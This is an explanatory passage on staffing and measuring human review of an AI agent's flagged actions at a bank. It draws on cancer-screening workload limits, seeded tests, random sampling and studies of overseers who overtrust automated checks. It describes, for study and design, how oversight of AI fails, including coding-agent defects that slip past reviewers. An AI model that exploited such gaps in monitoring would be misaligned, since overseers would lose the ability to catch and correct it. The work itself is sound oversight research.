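The bank doesn't know at first that 50 actions are harmful or that its check flags 40 of them. It has to estimate each stage separately, and each of the usual measures can be misleading.

**Queue age** shows whether reviewers are keeping up only if unread flags stay in the queue. In this example they expire every evening, so no flag is more than a day old even though half go unread. The bank should count expired flags as well.

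**Time per case** shows whether reviewers are hurrying. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on dividing software work between AI models and people, recommends comparing it with the time available for the decision. The paper says an action shouldn't be in an approval queue if a competent reviewer needs more time than is available.

**The override rate** is the share of cases in which reviewers reject what the agent wants to do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats a rate of zero as proof that nobody is reviewing, provided the machine is known to make errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate isn't necessarily good either, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. At first, reviewers in the example correctly stop about 3 per cent of the flags they read, and this rises to 6 per cent once the false alarms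 have been halved. The rate rises even though the reviewers haven't improved, so a target for it would reward or punish them for the quality of the check.

**Seeded tests** measure the catch rate. The bank can also run known harmful actions through the automated check to see how many it flags. Both results depend on how realistic the test cases are. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. In the same study, 51 screeners were asked to look for signs that such images were artificial.

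Reviewers' own assessments are not a reliable measure of how well they are doing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes between how carefully people think they checked an agent's work, what they did to check it, and whether they fixed a planted defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects, having run generic checks that weren't suited to finding them.

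**Random samples of unflagged actions** are the only way to find kinds of harm that nobody has thought to plant. They take a lot of reviewer time when harm is rare. A reviewer at the bank needs a full day to read 100 unflagged actions, and at that rate would come across a harmful one about every nine days. The bank would have to sample 3,000 and find nothing harmful to be 95 per cent confident that the check was missing fewer than nine harmful actions a day, even if the reviewers recognised every harmful action in the sample.

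Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have more experience with such samples. New York State's Wadsworth Center (2016) proposed that laboratories re-examine at least 10 per cent of the slides they had read as negative. They would choose the slides at random, include slides from patients at increased risk, and count the extra reading towards each person's workload limit. At the bank, 10 per cent would occupy about nine reviewers, so the bank would have to sample less and concentrate on its riskiest payments.

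A sample should also show how serious the missed cases are. In *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides*, specialists examined 29,625 slides that an AI had classified as negative. They found abnormalities in about 510 of them (1.72 per cent), all of milder kinds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep a similar record for random samples of AI-written work, noting whether anyone reviewed it, what defects it had, how severe they were and when someone found them.

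### How much can one reviewer handle?

The example assumes that a reviewer can examine 100 flags a day at a steady catch rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and time period. To judge whether the load is sustainable, an organisation would track queue age, approvals per hour, time per case, seeded tests, and how often reviewers override or escalate. Kasneci and Kasneci instead propose a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions.

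The Australian framework gives no numbers. Its account of overload cites two literature reviews, from 1997 and 2022, about how people misuse automation and rely on it too much. Both support the concern that tired reviewers approve things by reflex, but neither tests a particular limit. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, finds that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have used simulated conditions.

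Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no errors on the first 50 cases and then becomes less reliable with each additional one. When the reviewer was sent 72 per cent of an agent's actions, 22 per cent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39 per cent when the reviewer was sent every action. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people.

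Cervical screening provides better evidence, because US law limits how many slides one person may read. The rule, as quoted by the professional society ASCT (2012), sets a maximum of 100 slides a day and forbids laboratories from using it as a target. Each reader also has a personal limit based on measured performance, which the laboratory reassesses at least every six months.

*The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites research in which readers spent 3.7 minutes on each slide instead of 5. The share of slides they called abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 per cent, and false negatives rose from 3.8 to 7.0 per cent.

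On those figures, the faster readers still found about 8 per cent more abnormal slides per hour. That doesn't help a laboratory that has to read every patient's slide, but it could help the bank, which leaves half its flags unread. If each reviewer examined 125 flags instead of 100, the bank would stop more harmful actions as long as the catch rate stayed above 64 per cent. Once reviewers can read nearly all the flags, hurrying only makes them miss more harmful actions.

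A tool can also lead a regulator to raise a workload limit too far. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that when the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-assisted slide reader in 2003, it set the limit at 200 slides over at least eight hours. That pace allows 2.4 minutes per slide, down from 4.8 under the older limit. A later opinion piece in CAP Today argued that faster reading cancels out the equipment's gain in accuracy, and that the limits were too high for most people.

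Evidence from breast screening gives a reason not to rely on a time limit alone. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts reading the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England. Over a run of 200 cases with no break of 20 minutes or more, cancer detection didn't fall. The share of women called back for more tests fell from 4.7 to 3.2 per cent, mostly because the experts raised fewer false alarms.

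These experts set their own pace and chose when to rest, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to long or short sessions. A bank reviewer with a growing queue may not be able to choose either pace or breaks. The bank would do better to raise or lower the load in small steps and watch the results of the seeded tests than to copy a limit from medicine. *Informatics applied to cytology* makes the related point that new tools take time to learn, so the bank shouldn't raise the limit as soon as it installs one.

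### When people and checks miss the same cases

The formula assumes that reviewers would recognise the 10 unflagged harmful actions as reliably as the 40 flagged ones. They may be much worse at it, because an action that the software doesn't flag may look ordinary to a person too. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people were only about a third as likely to reject a dangerous command if the automated check had allowed it. If the bank's reviewers had the same weakness, they would catch about 27 per cent of unflagged harmful actions. Hiring more than 90 reviewers to read everything would then stop only three more harmful actions a day.

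A second AI check may miss the same errors as the first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time.

Even a fully independent check could make things worse. Suppose the bank has halved its false alarms and trained its reviewers, and then adds a second check that flags 8 of the 10 missed actions and 5 per cent of the unflagged harmless ones. The queue grows from 538 flags to about 1,018, and five reviewers can again read only half of it. They would stop 21 harmful actions a day instead of 33. Jarmak warns that when harmful events are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers.

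Information that neither the reviewers nor the software has may help more. For example, the bank could text customers to confirm a transfer to a new account. Customers know whether they asked for a payment, even if it looks normal to everyone else, and reviewers spend time on a reply only if something is wrong.

### What the calculation leaves out

The daily count leaves out skills that people need only in an emergency. If the automated check failed for a day, five reviewers reading 500 random actions would stop about two of the 50 harmful ones. They would be much more useful if they could decide quickly which of the agent's activities to pause. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend job rotation, practice that preserves expertise and training in recognising fatigue. It is a position paper, so it doesn't show how much practice is enough. *Builder,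 Defender, Breaker* suggests testing reviewers' unaided catch rate at intervals and timing how long they take to halt the system in drills. The bank would need to set aside hours for this, even though reviewers would then read fewer flags.

The calculation also assumes that every purchase takes effect immediately. If the tool takes six months to install, about 1,860 harmful actions that it would have helped to stop go through in the meantime. A short course or experienced staff borrowed from other departments could help sooner. A permanent reviewer is a worse stopgap, because someone the bank starts recruiting now may not be fully trained until the tool is running, when a sixth reviewer would help less.

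Finally, the formula doesn't determine who is responsible for the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that an AI can't be punished or held accountable for what it does. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend making one person responsible for the safety of the whole system and setting failure levels at which the organisation must stop or reverse a release. At the bank, that person should approve the automated check's settings, because they determine how many harmful actions the reviewers never get a chance to stop.
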